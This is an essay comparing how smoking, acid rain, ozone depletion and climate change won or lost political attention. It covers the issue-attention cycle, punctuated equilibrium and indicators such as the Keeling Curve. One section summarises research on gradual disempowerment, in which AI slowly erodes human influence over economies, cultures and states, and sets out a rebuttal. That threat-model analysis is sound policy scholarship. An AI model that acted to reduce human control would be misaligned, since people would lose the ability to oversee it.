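# Slow-moving problems that won sustained political attention, and what carried them

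## Slow problems, political attention and the four main cases

A slow-moving problem is a harm that accumulates over years or decades, with no single moment when it becomes a crisis. The standard examples are smoking, acid rain, the thinning of the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, scientists had good evidence well before most people could see the damage, and the problem eventually reached the political agenda, the short list of problems that officials and legislators are working on. Other slow harms with strong evidence behind them never reached the agenda, or dropped off it after a few years. Scholars of politics disagree about why. Their disagreement became relevant to AI in 2025, when a group of AI researchers described an unprecedented slow harm, a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

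Slow-moving problems go by several names. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses "creeping crisis" for a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that grows over time, produces warning incidents, attracts uneven attention and gets too little response from the authorities. Its examples include antibiotic resistance and companies' accumulation of personal data. The political scientist Thomas Hale prefers "long problems", which he defined for Maertens (2024), in *Governing long problems*, as those whose cause and effect span more than one human generation. Hale's definition is stricter. It excludes smoking, since a person who starts at eighteen may fall ill at sixty, yet smoking posed much the same political difficulty as climate change, so the broader definition is more useful for comparing cases.

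### Why sudden problems crowd out slow ones

Slow problems struggle to win political attention for four reasons. The harm comes late, the victims are scattered, nothing happens on a particular day for a journalist to report, and the costs of acting fall on a few firms or industries that notice them at once.

Delay matters because the people a problem hurts are usually the ones who push for change. When the harm lies decades ahead, Hale argues, many of those people do not exist yet, and their interests reach politics only as "shadows" that living people have to interpret. He also describes an "early action paradox", in which a government has to act on a long problem before its effects arrive, while the science is uncertain and salience (how much a problem matters to the public at a given time) is low. These conditions favor opponents of action. Voters make this worse. *Myopic Voters and Natural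 Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness beforehand. The paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of damage.

Researchers can study the effect of lacking a news event by comparing slow and sudden natural disasters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by Eisensee and Strömberg, covers about 5,000 disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so a link between the two is weak evidence that coverage brings aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at how much other news was competing for airtime, which has nothing to do with how badly the victims need help. For example, two storms of similar size struck India about a year apart.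 American networks covered the first, and the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later, which released aid. The second struck on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta, the networks ignored it, and its victims received no US government relief. Across the whole sample, US officials were less likely to declare a disaster during the Olympic Games. The type of disaster also affected coverage. A drought had to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one.

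Thiemo Fetzer and Prashant Garg have since found a similar bias in a much larger body of news. The University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) reports that they matched more than 2,600 disasters since 2016 with stories from 20,000 news sources in 190 countries. Earthquakes, eruptions, avalanches and forest fires drew foreign coverage, while droughts and floods drew little. The University of Warwick, where Fetzer also works, reports that the volume of articles about a country rose by 7.4% after an earthquake but showed no systematic rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Both studies measure how the media treat disasters in other countries, and a government's own agenda probably depends more on news at home. Harms that lack even a drought's definite place and season presumably get less coverage still, though that is an inference from these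 results and nobody has measured it in the same way.

Scattered victims and concentrated costs are parts of the same problem. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a large group whose members each have a small stake will fail to organise, because each can leave the effort to the others. Clean air is the textbook case, since everyone benefits a little while a few companies that already have lobbyists pay for it. In the 1998 essay *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, the political scientist Melnick compares this argument with the record of American environmental law and finds the theory "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". Large environmental groups survived, and the rules grew stricter over time. Olson's argument therefore explains why slow problems start at a disadvantage, but it does not show that they must lose.

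Boin and colleagues add that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and still decide to live with it, because many people depend on its causes, such as cheap antibiotics and cars that burn fuel. Treating a symptom can also do harm by letting attention drift away while the underlying threat grows.

### Attention, action and outcome

People often say a problem "got attention" when they mean a government acted on it, or that a government "dealt with" a problem when they mean it passed a law. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

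Attention is the time and concern that the public, the media and officials give to a problem. The simplest measure is a count of news stories, often from a single newspaper such as the *New York Times*, which researchers use to represent the press as a whole. The longest-running American measure of public attention is Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. *Gallup's Most Important Problem*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, sorts the answers by topic. It uses the coding scheme of the Policy Agendas Project, which also classifies congressional hearings and laws, so readers can compare public concern with what Congress was doing in the same year. Researchers usually measure legislators' attention by the number of committee hearings.

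Gallup's question measures how problems rank, and action on a problem can have wide support even if the problem never ranks high. Melnick reports that in 1989 about 70% of Americans agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" whatever the cost. Very few of them would have called the environment the country's most important problem. News counts and rankings don't capture this broad, quiet support, but it can still move legislators if they believe somebody could turn it into anger at the next election.

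Government action means laws, treaties, budgets, taxes and enforcement. Researchers count statutes and track spending, but a warning label and a ban each add one to the count, so researchers also need to read the laws.

Outcome is the state of the problem. For smoking, it is the share of adults who smoke and, later, deaths from lung cancer. For acid rain, it is tonnes of sulphur dioxide and the acidity of rain and lakes; for ozone, the thickness of the layer over a given place; and for climate change, the concentration of carbon dioxide and the average temperature. A policy may be working decades before outcomes improve. The main ozone-destroying chemicals stay in the air for fifty years or more, and lung cancer rates trail smoking rates by twenty to thirty years.

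Each of the three can change without the others. Members of Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s, as Melnick notes, but passed none until 1990, so the issue had years of attention without action. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global emissions kept rising. Boin and colleagues similarly distinguish between the attention a threat receives and how fast it develops, and they ask under what conditions the two align. They observe that declaring a "climate emergency" did little to make politicians less hesitant.

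### The four cases

The table gives the main dates. Where two dates appear, the earlier one marks the start of the process.

| Problem | First solid evidence | Arrival on the agenda | First major law or treaty | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1950: British and American studies link cigarettes to lung cancer | 1964: report of the US Surgeon General | 1965: US law requiring warning labels; 2003: World Health Organization tobacco treaty | About one US adult in ten smokes, against 42% in 1965; tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year worldwide |
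| Acid rain | 1968: Svante Odén traces acid rain in Scandinavia to sulphur from abroad | 1972: UN environment conference in Stockholm | 1979: European and North American treaty on long-range air pollution; 1990: US Clean Air Act amendments | US power-plant sulphur dioxide down more than 90% since 1990; some lakes and soils still recovering |
| Ozone depletion | 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland show how chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone | Mid-1970s in the United States; 1985 worldwide, with the Antarctic ozone hole | 1987: Montreal Protocol | About 99% of the controlled chemicals gone from use; Antarctic recovery expected around 2066 |
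| Climate change | 1979: US National Academy of Sciences panel estimates the warming from doubled carbon dioxide | 1988: James Hansen's Senate testimony; founding of the UN's climate science panel | 1992: UN climate convention | Carbon dioxide still rising; 2024 the first calendar year about 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels |

Several of these dates are debatable. Chemists understood the basic physics of the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, and someone who wanted proof of ozone loss rather than a sound theory would choose 1985 over 1974. The dates are also skewed towards the United States and Europe, where most of the early science and laws came from.

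With those allowances, the interval between first evidence and first law or treaty is surprisingly similar across the four cases: fifteen years for smoking, eleven for acid rain, and thirteen each for ozone and climate change. The outcomes differ widely. Ozone and acid rain are largely success stories, smoking has collapsed in some countries but persists in many others, and climate change is getting worse. A first law is therefore a poor guide to what will follow. The American labelling law of 1965 was weak, and it barred the states from requiring stronger warnings on the packet. Most of the fall in smoking came later, through taxes, smoking bans, lawsuits and changing social norms, and it required people to keep raising the subject for decades after the first alarm.

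All four problems reached the political agenda. Someone who compares only these four could easily mistake a feature of every slow problem for the reason these kept political attention, so any explanation must also account for the problems that faded.

### Carriers

A carrier is anything that keeps a problem on the agenda after the first alarm. The term covers five kinds. An indicator is a regularly published measurement of whether a problem is getting better or worse, such as the carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. An assessment body is an official group of experts that reviews the science on a schedule, such as the UN's climate panel. A symbolic event is an occurrence, image or testimony that comes to stand for the whole problem; political scientists call it a focusing event if it is sudden and harmful. The ozone hole served as a symbol although people saw it only as a coloured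 patch on a satellite map. Organisations are carriers when they have the staff and money to work on one problem for years, even when the public is thinking about something else. Scheduled meetings, such as the yearly conferences under a treaty, oblige ministers and reporters to return to the subject whether or not anything has happened.

Calling something a carrier implies that it causes attention to last, but indicators and treaty meetings may instead persist because people already care. Some scholars doubt that anything sustains attention for long. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem normally fades before anyone has solved it. Others emphasize the cost of the remedy, and would expect the ozone treaty to succeed even without the famous map.

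### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the new candidate for this list, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human labour and judgement in them. Discussion of extreme risk from AI had mostly concerned deliberate misuse or a sudden seizure of control by AI systems. This process involves no such seizure, but by its end people would be unable to command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent.

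The argument rests on the claim that large institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in this view, is that economies, cultures and states have always needed people to run them, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, that need weakens, and explicit control weakens with it.

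In the economy, the example is wages. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers, who live largely on wages, account for about 70% of spending. If firms replace workers with AI, the money that lets ordinary people influence what gets produced goes elsewhere. In culture, the example is companionship and news. People who get friendship, advice and news from AI systems may be content, but they have still given up some of their say in which ideas spread. For the state, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. A government funded by AI companies' profits would be in a similar position.

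All four handicaps apply here. The harm builds up through many small decisions, most of them sensible for whoever makes them, and no date marks when people have lost control. The victims are everyone, which in Olson's terms is the hardest group to organise. Restraint would burden AI developers, the firms that use their products and governments that fear falling behind rivals. Ordinary economic figures may even look good in the meantime. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a government watching wages would see an encouraging trend until rather late.

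Disempowerment differs from the older cases in two ways that make the comparison harder. Scientists could measure sulphur or ozone with instruments, but there is no agreed measure of human influence, although Kulveit and colleagues propose some. Disempowerment would also wear down the bargaining power and political weight that citizens would need in order to object to it, whereas acid rain did not weaken the votes of the people who wanted to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a small precedent, since it used its wealth for decades to influence law and public attitudes.

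Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, disputes that the process would be so quiet. He objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive and include only the feedback that speeds disempowerment, leaving out the kind that would check it. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the 2023 strike over AI by Hollywood writers, and he expects different political systems to take different paths. He concedes, though, that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. If he is right, gradual disempowerment would reach the public in bursts, through layoffs, strikes and open political conflict, and the difficulty would be sustaining attention in the quiet years between them.

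## The view that attention always fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that nearly every domestic problem in the United States, however important, normally gets little public attention. He was writing two years after the first Earth Day, when pollution had suddenly become a national cause although the air and water had changed much more slowly than the public mood. He concluded that attention follows its own pattern, the issue-attention cycle, and only loosely tracks the state of the problem. If he was right, a carrier can delay the loss of interest in a slow problem but probably can't prevent it.

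### The issue-attention cycle

The cycle begins with the pre-problem stage, in which a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed but the public is not. Then one or more dramatic events bring alarmed discovery, which Downs says comes with euphoria because Americans expect to solve any problem quickly and without rearranging society. Next, people realise that a solution would be expensive and, harder still, that many problems come from arrangements that benefit millions of people, as smog comes from the cars they drive. Interest then declines gradually as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By this time a newer issue is usually in its own discovery stage. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue sits in limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

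Downs thought only some problems were likely to go through this cycle, those with three traits, at least to some degree. The problem hurts a minority, usually under 15% of the population, much more than it hurts most people. The suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Race riots held attention while they were on television every night, and interest in their causes dropped once the riots ended or the networks covered them less.

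Climate change had all three traits when it reached the political agenda in 1988. Few people in rich countries were suffering from it, most of them benefited from cheap fossil fuel, and there was little to film. Ozone depletion fits less well, because it exposes nearly everyone to more ultraviolet light.

Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues. *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018) lists his five reasons. Pollution was visible and plainly threatening. It threatened much of the population, not just a minority. The public could blame it on a small group of rich and powerful people. Cleaning it up would create an industry with a commercial interest in the subject, and "the environment" was vague enough for almost any cause to attach itself to it. Carbon dioxide fits these reasons less well than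 the pollution Downs had in mind, because nobody can see it and everyone who drives a car or heats a house shares the blame.

He still expected attention to decline, and he thought the country was already weighing the costs in 1972. Over the next two decades, he proved partly right. In Resources' *Environmental Issues of the 1980s*, a discussion from the Carter years, one speaker cited a poll in which 62% of respondents preferred paying higher prices to having more pollution, and judged that support had held up remarkably well for a decade. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, writing in the Los Angeles Times (1995), thought the press had stayed excited for almost ten years after Earth Day. By then she had seen environmental coverage go through the full cycle twice, which suggests that attention can return after it fades.

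Downs wrote that governments create agencies, programmes and policies during the peak of public interest, and that these almost always persist after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of President Johnson's War on Poverty that was still running in 1972. Congress replaced the office within three years, but Head Start, the preschool programme the office began in 1965, still exists. Because such institutions persist, Downs thought that a problem which has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one nobody has discovered. His full claim, that intense interest fades but attention settles at a higher level than before, is much less gloomy than the phrase "issue-attention cycle" suggests.

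### Limited space

Downs explained fading mostly by how people feel, while the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that problems compete for limited space. This competition takes place in public arenas such as newspapers, television, legislatures, courts, charities and research foundations, each of which has a limited carrying capacity. A front page has a fixed number of columns, a committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation has limited money and staff time. Individuals can also worry about only so much beyond their own lives. The number of problems a society discusses therefore depends on these limits and has little to do with how many harmful conditions exist.

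Selection within the arenas favours drama and novelty. Journalists, officials and activists also watch one another, so a problem that succeeds in one arena tends to spread to the others and then saturate them all. Eisensee and Strömberg found that foreign disasters got less American help during the Olympic Games. Hilgartner and Bosk would predict this, since the Games took up the airtime. A slow problem competes badly in these arenas because the evidence for it usually changes little from year to year.

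Hilgartner and Bosk also doubted that problems move through stages in order. A problem can be stale on television while lawyers are just beginning to bring it to court, so it may be in several of Downs's stages at once. This makes the cycle hard to test, because the result may depend on which arena the researcher studies.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology to describe a different pattern, in which policy hardly moves for decades and then changes a great deal within a few years. Like Hilgartner and Bosk, they start from limited attention. Legislators and reporters cannot follow everything, so most of the time they leave a subject to specialists. One group of specialists may come to dominate the subject and decide who else has a right to take part,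 an arrangement Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly.

A policy monopoly depends on a policy image, an accepted way of describing the subject that combines facts and tone. If people associate tobacco with jobs, exports and tax revenue, then growers, manufacturers and the agriculture committees seem the natural ones to deal with it, and doctors have no special standing. As long as that image lasts, insiders answer complaints with small concessions, other politicians see no reason to interfere, and critics give up. This dampening of challenges is called negative feedback, and it keeps policy near where it was.

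Critics who cannot win inside the monopoly can look for another venue, meaning any institution with authority over the subject, such as a court, a regulator, a different committee or a state legislature. News coverage of a success there spreads a new image of the subject, which makes the next success easier, so the feedback is now positive. When attention moves on, as Downs would expect, the new rules and offices remain, and another period of stability begins. Baumgartner and Jones add that monopolies tend to form when there is enthusiasm for a subject and to break up when there is criticism of it.

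*A 'Multiple Lenses' Approach to Policy Change* (Cairney, 2007) summarises one of their cases, American smoking policy. In the early twentieth century the press paid little attention to tobacco, most government attention was favourable, and cigarettes were seen as glamorous. From the 1960s coverage grew and turned hostile, and consumption fell. Critics also challenged the image of tobacco as an economic asset by pointing to rising health insurance costs and lower productivity at work.

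It mattered a great deal which public body was dealing with smoking. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, proposed health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Congress, where members from tobacco states were powerful, replaced the proposal with the weaker labelling law of 1965. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials also had to give time to the case against smoking. Cigarette commercials left American television and radio at the start of 1971. Campaigners later took the issue to city councils and state legislatures.

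### Tests on government activity

Downs relied on his own impressions of American public life and gave no counts. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tried to supply them in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They reasoned that a government that takes a problem seriously usually creates or rearranges an office to deal with it, which leaves a record. Using the *U.S. Government Manual* for March 1933 to July 1982, they coded 2,071 changes to federal organisations as initiations (new bodies), successions (replacements of existing bodies) or terminations, then sorted them by policy area and decade.

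Almost every area had a clear peak. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with answers from 79 polls to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas the organisational peak fell in the same decade as the peak of public concern, and in four more it came a decade later. Welfare was the only area where the organisational peak came first. Decades are a very coarse unit, but the pattern is at least consistent with a government that responds to public concern.

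What happened after the peaks matters more for slow problems. Peters and Hogwood reported 66% more activity after the peak decade than before it, averaged over five areas, and took this as support for Downs's claim that attention settles above its earlier level. The figure deserves some caution because their last "decade" covers twelve and a half years and their first less than seven, which inflates the later counts. Transport had 22 changes in that long last period, against about 20 in each of the three periods before its peak, so its yearly rate did not rise. The five areas exclude housing, which peaked in the 1940s and shows no rise afterwards. They include education, although by Peters and Hogwood's own figures it peaked in the last period and so had no aftermath to measure. The other three, defence, foreign affairs and welfare, do show a rise.

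The study cannot show whether attention to the environment, Downs's own example, later faded, because two-thirds of the 33 environmental changes came in the last period it covers and its data end in 1982.

In commerce, successions rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. New Deal bodies mostly gave way to other bodies with similar tasks, as the Office of Economic Opportunity later did. Once a government has set up an office for a problem, it tends to keep one, though it may replace the original.

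Evidence for punctuated equilibrium comes mainly from budgets. Baumgartner and Jones later measured yearly changes in categories of US federal spending since the 1940s and found that most were tiny, a few were enormous, and moderate changes were rarer than in a bell curve. These results support the pattern of long stability and sudden change, but they cannot show that a new policy image caused any particular jump.

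Cairney tested the model on British smoking policy, which at first seems to fit it perfectly. For decades ministers relied on voluntary agreements with tobacco companies. Then Parliament banned tobacco advertising in 2002 and voted in 2006 to ban smoking in enclosed public places in England, a year after Scotland had legislated. But Cairney's interviews with people in the main organisations involved produced two different accounts of these events.

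British tobacco policy has two competing histories. In one, the industry had a monopoly over policy. Its council had close ties to the Treasury and the trade department, and tobacco brought in £4 billion in tax in 1981. Between 1956 and 1959 the Ministry of Health spent less than £5,000 on messages against smoking, while the companies spent £27 million on advertising. Nobody enforced the voluntary agreements properly, so the laws of the 2000s were a break with the past. In the other history, which health officials preferred, policy had tightened gradually. The government banned television advertising in 1965, agreed on packet warnings in 1971 and raised taxes on health grounds from the 1970s. Doctors had always had access to ministers, and the 2006 smoking ban was the last in this series of measures.

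Punctuated equilibrium fits the account of tobacco policy as a policy monopoly, but the account of gradual tightening contains no sudden change for it to explain. Cairney also objects that Baumgartner and Jones do not show that attention caused the change. American coverage of tobacco was intense and hostile, yet the federal response rarely matched it, and before the 1990s most progress came through the courts and lower levels of government. The English smoking ban gives them some support. After the cabinet rejected a complete ban and even a compromise that exempted only private clubs, the decision moved to a different venue, Parliament, which voted for the complete ban.

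American states provide a harder test because campaigners could try fifty legislatures. Givel (2008), in *Assessing Material and Symbolic Variations in Punctuated Equilibrium*, followed state tobacco policies from 1990 to 2006 and found no punctuations, or sudden bursts of change. Some policies stayed level, some rose in a straight line, and some oscillated gently upward. Most of the change was symbolic, with partial exceptions for licensing, higher taxes and clean indoor air laws. Givel attributes this pattern to the balance of power among interest groups. Smoking kept falling during these years, so a slow problem can evidently improve through many small steps without a burst.

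### Climate change in the news

News counts are the closest thing to a direct test of Downs, and researchers have counted coverage of climate change for decades. Katherine McComas and James Shanahan (1999) studied the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995 and found that coverage rose and then fell. Danger and consequences were more prominent during the rise, and the economics of dealing with the problem got more attention later, which is close to Downs's sequence of alarm and then cost. Fortunato and Penteado cite this work against the political scientist Michael Howlett, who had complained that Downs's "cycle" is a straight line of stages, that Downs is vague about which problems it covers, and that no empirical study had found such a cycle.

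Attention can fall for years at a time and still rise over a longer period. Barkemeyer and Holt (2011), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, found a clear upward trajectory in coverage of climate change and related subjects in 112 newspapers from around the world. The master's project *Searching for Solutions that Stick* (2012) describes a decline in American attention to climate change in a study of 2007 to 2011. Both findings can be true if each low point is higher than the last.

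The longest regular count of climate change coverage comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, which has tracked coverage worldwide every month since 2004. Coverage peaked in 2007, at the end of 2009, in 2019 and, at its highest, in late 2021, and several of the peaks coincided with summits. It fell between peaks, but even in the trough of the early 2010s it was above its 2004 level, and in 2020, when the pandemic took over the news, it was still much higher than in that trough. The low points therefore rose for about fifteen years. Coverage has dropped a long way since 2021 and was still falling in 2025, so it is too early to say whether the next trough will be higher than the last.

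Raw counts of stories are a weak measure of attention because newspapers have shrunk and now publish fewer stories. *What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change?* (2014) avoids this problem by measuring climate stories as a share of everything published in two leading newspapers in each of three countries, Australia, Germany and India. Finding out whether the decline since 2021 reflects boredom would require the same correction.

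Public worry moved much less than the news. Since 1989 Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about a list of environmental problems. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) shows that, up to 2010, average worry about global warming stayed in a narrow band between "only a little" and "a fair amount". In the last three years of the series the average dropped, and the share who worried a great deal fell 13 points to 28%, but average worry had never been high.

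Although the average held steady, the parties moved apart. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought global warming had already begun rose from 46% to 76%, while the Republican share fell from 47% to 41%. Guber found that the parties diverged only among people who felt they understood the subject, presumably because those people knew what their party's leaders thought. Downs, who expected the public to get discouraged or bored as it learned the cost, did not expect this division.

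A split like that may help keep attention on a subject, since each side has a reason to keep fighting about it. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around?* uses gun control, which also divides the American parties, as a case of attention that lasted when, under the issue-attention cycle, it should have collapsed. In Europe the divide has a more formal basis in Green parties. The political scientist Robert Rohrschneider told the University of Kansas, in *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession* (2015), that environmentalists once made headway only after economic worries had eased. Green parties then won seats in many countries, and interest survived the 2008 recession because an "infrastructure" now sustained it. These permanent parties are a more substantial legacy than the programmes Downs expected a period of attention to leave behind.

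### Where the models fail

Downs was right that public interest in a problem usually collapses before anyone has solved it. Climate coverage collapsed after 1990, 2009 and 2021. But he assumed that conditions are normally worst before the public notices them, as he thought they had been for poverty and malnutrition. Slow problems keep getting worse after the public notices them. The air held about 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1988 and holds more than 420 now, so each time attention returns, the problem is worse and there are more events to report. That may be why attention to climate change has had several peaks instead of one peak followed by limbo.

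News counts also make a problem that is being solved look like one the public has tired of. Ozone depletion and acid rain left the front pages in the 1990s, and a chart of their coverage would look like a textbook issue-attention cycle, but by then governments had passed the laws that were dealing with them. Downs's model is about problems that remain largely unsolved, so a researcher needs to check whether a problem was being solved before counting a decline in its coverage as evidence for the model.

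Hilgartner and Bosk's model explains well why climate coverage dropped in 2020, when the pandemic filled nearly every arena. It does less well at explaining 2021, when climate coverage reached a record high although the pandemic was still in the news every day. Limited space explains why problems compete for attention, but not which ones win or why some regain the attention they lost.

Punctuated equilibrium describes American acid rain policy fairly well, since a decade of stalemate ended in a strong law in 1990. But much of the change came from new people taking office. George Mitchell of Maine had succeeded Robert Byrd, from the coal state of West Virginia, as Senate majority leader, and the new president, George H. W. Bush, wanted a bill. On climate change, surges of attention in 1988, 2007 and 2009 produced no major federal law. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, with its large subsidies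 for clean energy, looked like a punctuation, and under the model a period of stability should have followed. Instead, Congress cut back many of the subsidies in July 2025, less than three years after passing them. Downs observed that what governments create at a peak of attention often outlasts it, but the winners of the next election can still undo it.

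## The view that measured indicators hold attention

Some political scientists think a regularly published measurement can keep political attention on a problem, because it turns a harm that nobody can see into a trend that officials have to explain. The idea goes back to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which studied why American officials in health and transport took some subjects seriously and ignored others. A series of measurements may also outlast a law, because it costs far less than a programme of subsidies and meets less opposition.

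### What a number does

Kingdon argued that a bad condition people put up with becomes a problem when they come to believe somebody should do something about it. He thought officials learn of problems through indicators, through focusing events such as disasters, and through feedback on existing programmes, such as complaints and evaluations. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis present his framework as explaining policymaking when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Problems, proposed policies and political events run in largely separate streams, and a subject is likely to advance when somebody joins them. An indicator can add to the problem stream, but it does not provide a workable policy or a government that wants one.

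The unemployment rate is a good example of a number that holds politicians' attention. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it monthly, reporters cover it whether it has risen or fallen, and the White House has to comment. Hardly anyone could tell from their own street that unemployment had gone from 4% to 4.5%. People can use the figure to compare years and presidents, and each release gives journalists a news event, which slow problems otherwise lack.

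Few researchers have tested whether indicators work this way. In *Information Matters…Sometimes* (Discover Society, 2017), the political scientist Rob DeLeo complains that most studies mention a rise in cases only in passing and never ask when or how it influenced anyone. He compared American policy on avian influenza, swine influenza and Ebola. According to his summary in *Data Matters…Sometimes* (Policy & Politics, 2017), officials often ignore an indicator that rises gradually, as they ignored the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. But when a gradual indicator does reach the agenda, substantial change is much more likely than after a sudden jump. Cases of avian influenza built up slowly enough for people to work out solutions and assemble votes. The evidence is thin, since it covers only three diseases in one country, and they spread over years, not decades. Still, it suggests that a slow rise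 can help when people use the time to prepare a response.

### The Keeling Curve

The best-known indicator of a slow problem is the Keeling Curve, a graph of the carbon dioxide concentration in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography started the measurements in March 1958. Earlier readings by other scientists varied so much that nobody could tell whether the gas was building up. Keeling put his instrument about 3,400 metres up, far from cities and forests. It shines infrared light through a sample of air and measures how much gets through, which depends on how much carbon dioxide is there to absorb it. Scientists keep the instrument accurate by regularly checking it against bottled gas of known concentration. They discard readings taken when the wind brings gas from the volcano's vents or air from the vegetation below.

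The first reading was 313 parts per million, meaning 313 of every million molecules of dry air were carbon dioxide. Within two years Keeling could see a yearly cycle, caused by northern plants taking up the gas in summer and releasing it in winter. He could also see a small rise from each year to the next, which has continued ever since. The monthly average first passed 430 in May 2025, at the top of the yearly cycle. The rise has also sped up, from less than one part per million a year in the early 1960s to about two and a half in the past decade.

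The series has come close to ending several times. Budget cuts stopped the measurements for about three months in 1964, and Keeling spent much of his career defending his grants. Since 1974 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has kept a second, independent record at the same site, so each team can check the other. In late 2022 lava cut the observatory's road and power line, and the scientists measured from the neighbouring volcano, Maunakea, until they could return. In 2025 the White House proposed a budget that would have eliminated the NOAA research office that runs the observatory. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026, but it votes on the money every year, so the threat can return.

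### Smoking

Smoking was easy to see, but the damage it did took decades to appear and looked like any other illness. There was no figure connecting the two. In the late 1940s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, working for Britain's Medical Research Council, investigated why deaths from lung cancer had risen so steeply. They interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and compared each with a patient of the same sex and similar age who had a different illness. In their 1950 paper, only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 in the comparison group. Doll and Hill estimated that among people over 45, those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had perhaps fifty times the non-smokers' risk of lung cancer.

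This method relied on sick people's memories of how much they had smoked. In 1951 Doll and Hill therefore wrote to Britain's doctors, recorded the smoking habits of the roughly 40,000 who replied, and tracked their deaths. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per thousand among non-smokers and 1.66 per thousand among the heaviest smokers, about 24 times as high.

Sceptics replied that something else might cause both smoking and cancer. Ronald Fisher, the most eminent statistician of the time, suggested genes. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, and a hidden trait explains the whole difference, that trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a trait, and the larger the measured risk, the less believable the objection became.

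Health agencies turn these risks into a count of deaths. Suppose a share *p* of the population smokes and smokers have *R* times the risk of non-smokers. Smoking then causes a proportion *p*(*R* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)] of all cases. If 40% of adults smoke and their risk is tenfold, *p*(*R* − 1) is 3.6, and smoking causes 3.6 ÷ 4.6, or 78%, of cases. The US Surgeon General's office used a more detailed version, which treats former smokers separately, to estimate in 2014 that smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year.

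A 1954 Gallup survey found that 47% of American adults smoked cigarettes. Marshall (2014), in *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, reports that the share then fell from 40% in 1964 to 20% in 2013 and credits tobacco control measures with much of the fall. Legislators can therefore use the smoking rate to see how large the problem is and whether the last tax or ban helped.

### Lead in the blood

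Blood lead measurements are the clearest case of an indicator changing a decision. American refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines knocking. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to limit it, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. By 1982 the Reagan administration was considering relaxing the limits to help small refiners.

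By chance, government doctors had just finished a national health survey in which they took blood from nearly 10,000 people between 1976 and 1980. Over those four years, average blood lead had fallen by about 37% and refiners' use of lead by about half, with the two declining in step. The lead industry objected that the survey teams had visited different places in different years, which might explain the fall in blood lead. A panel of outside statisticians reviewed the data and judged the decline to be real. The EPA tightened the limit in 1982, cut it by another 90% from the start of 1986, and ended the sale of leaded petrol for ordinary cars ten years later. Small children in the United States averaged about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s and average less than one today.

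Catalytic converters would have removed much of this lead eventually, as drivers replaced their old cars. The survey probably determined how fast the lead was removed and whether the government reversed course. Public pressure played little part, since lead in petrol never came near the top of Gallup's list of the country's most important problems, but the officials who had to write the regulation were paying attention.

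### The conditions for a working indicator

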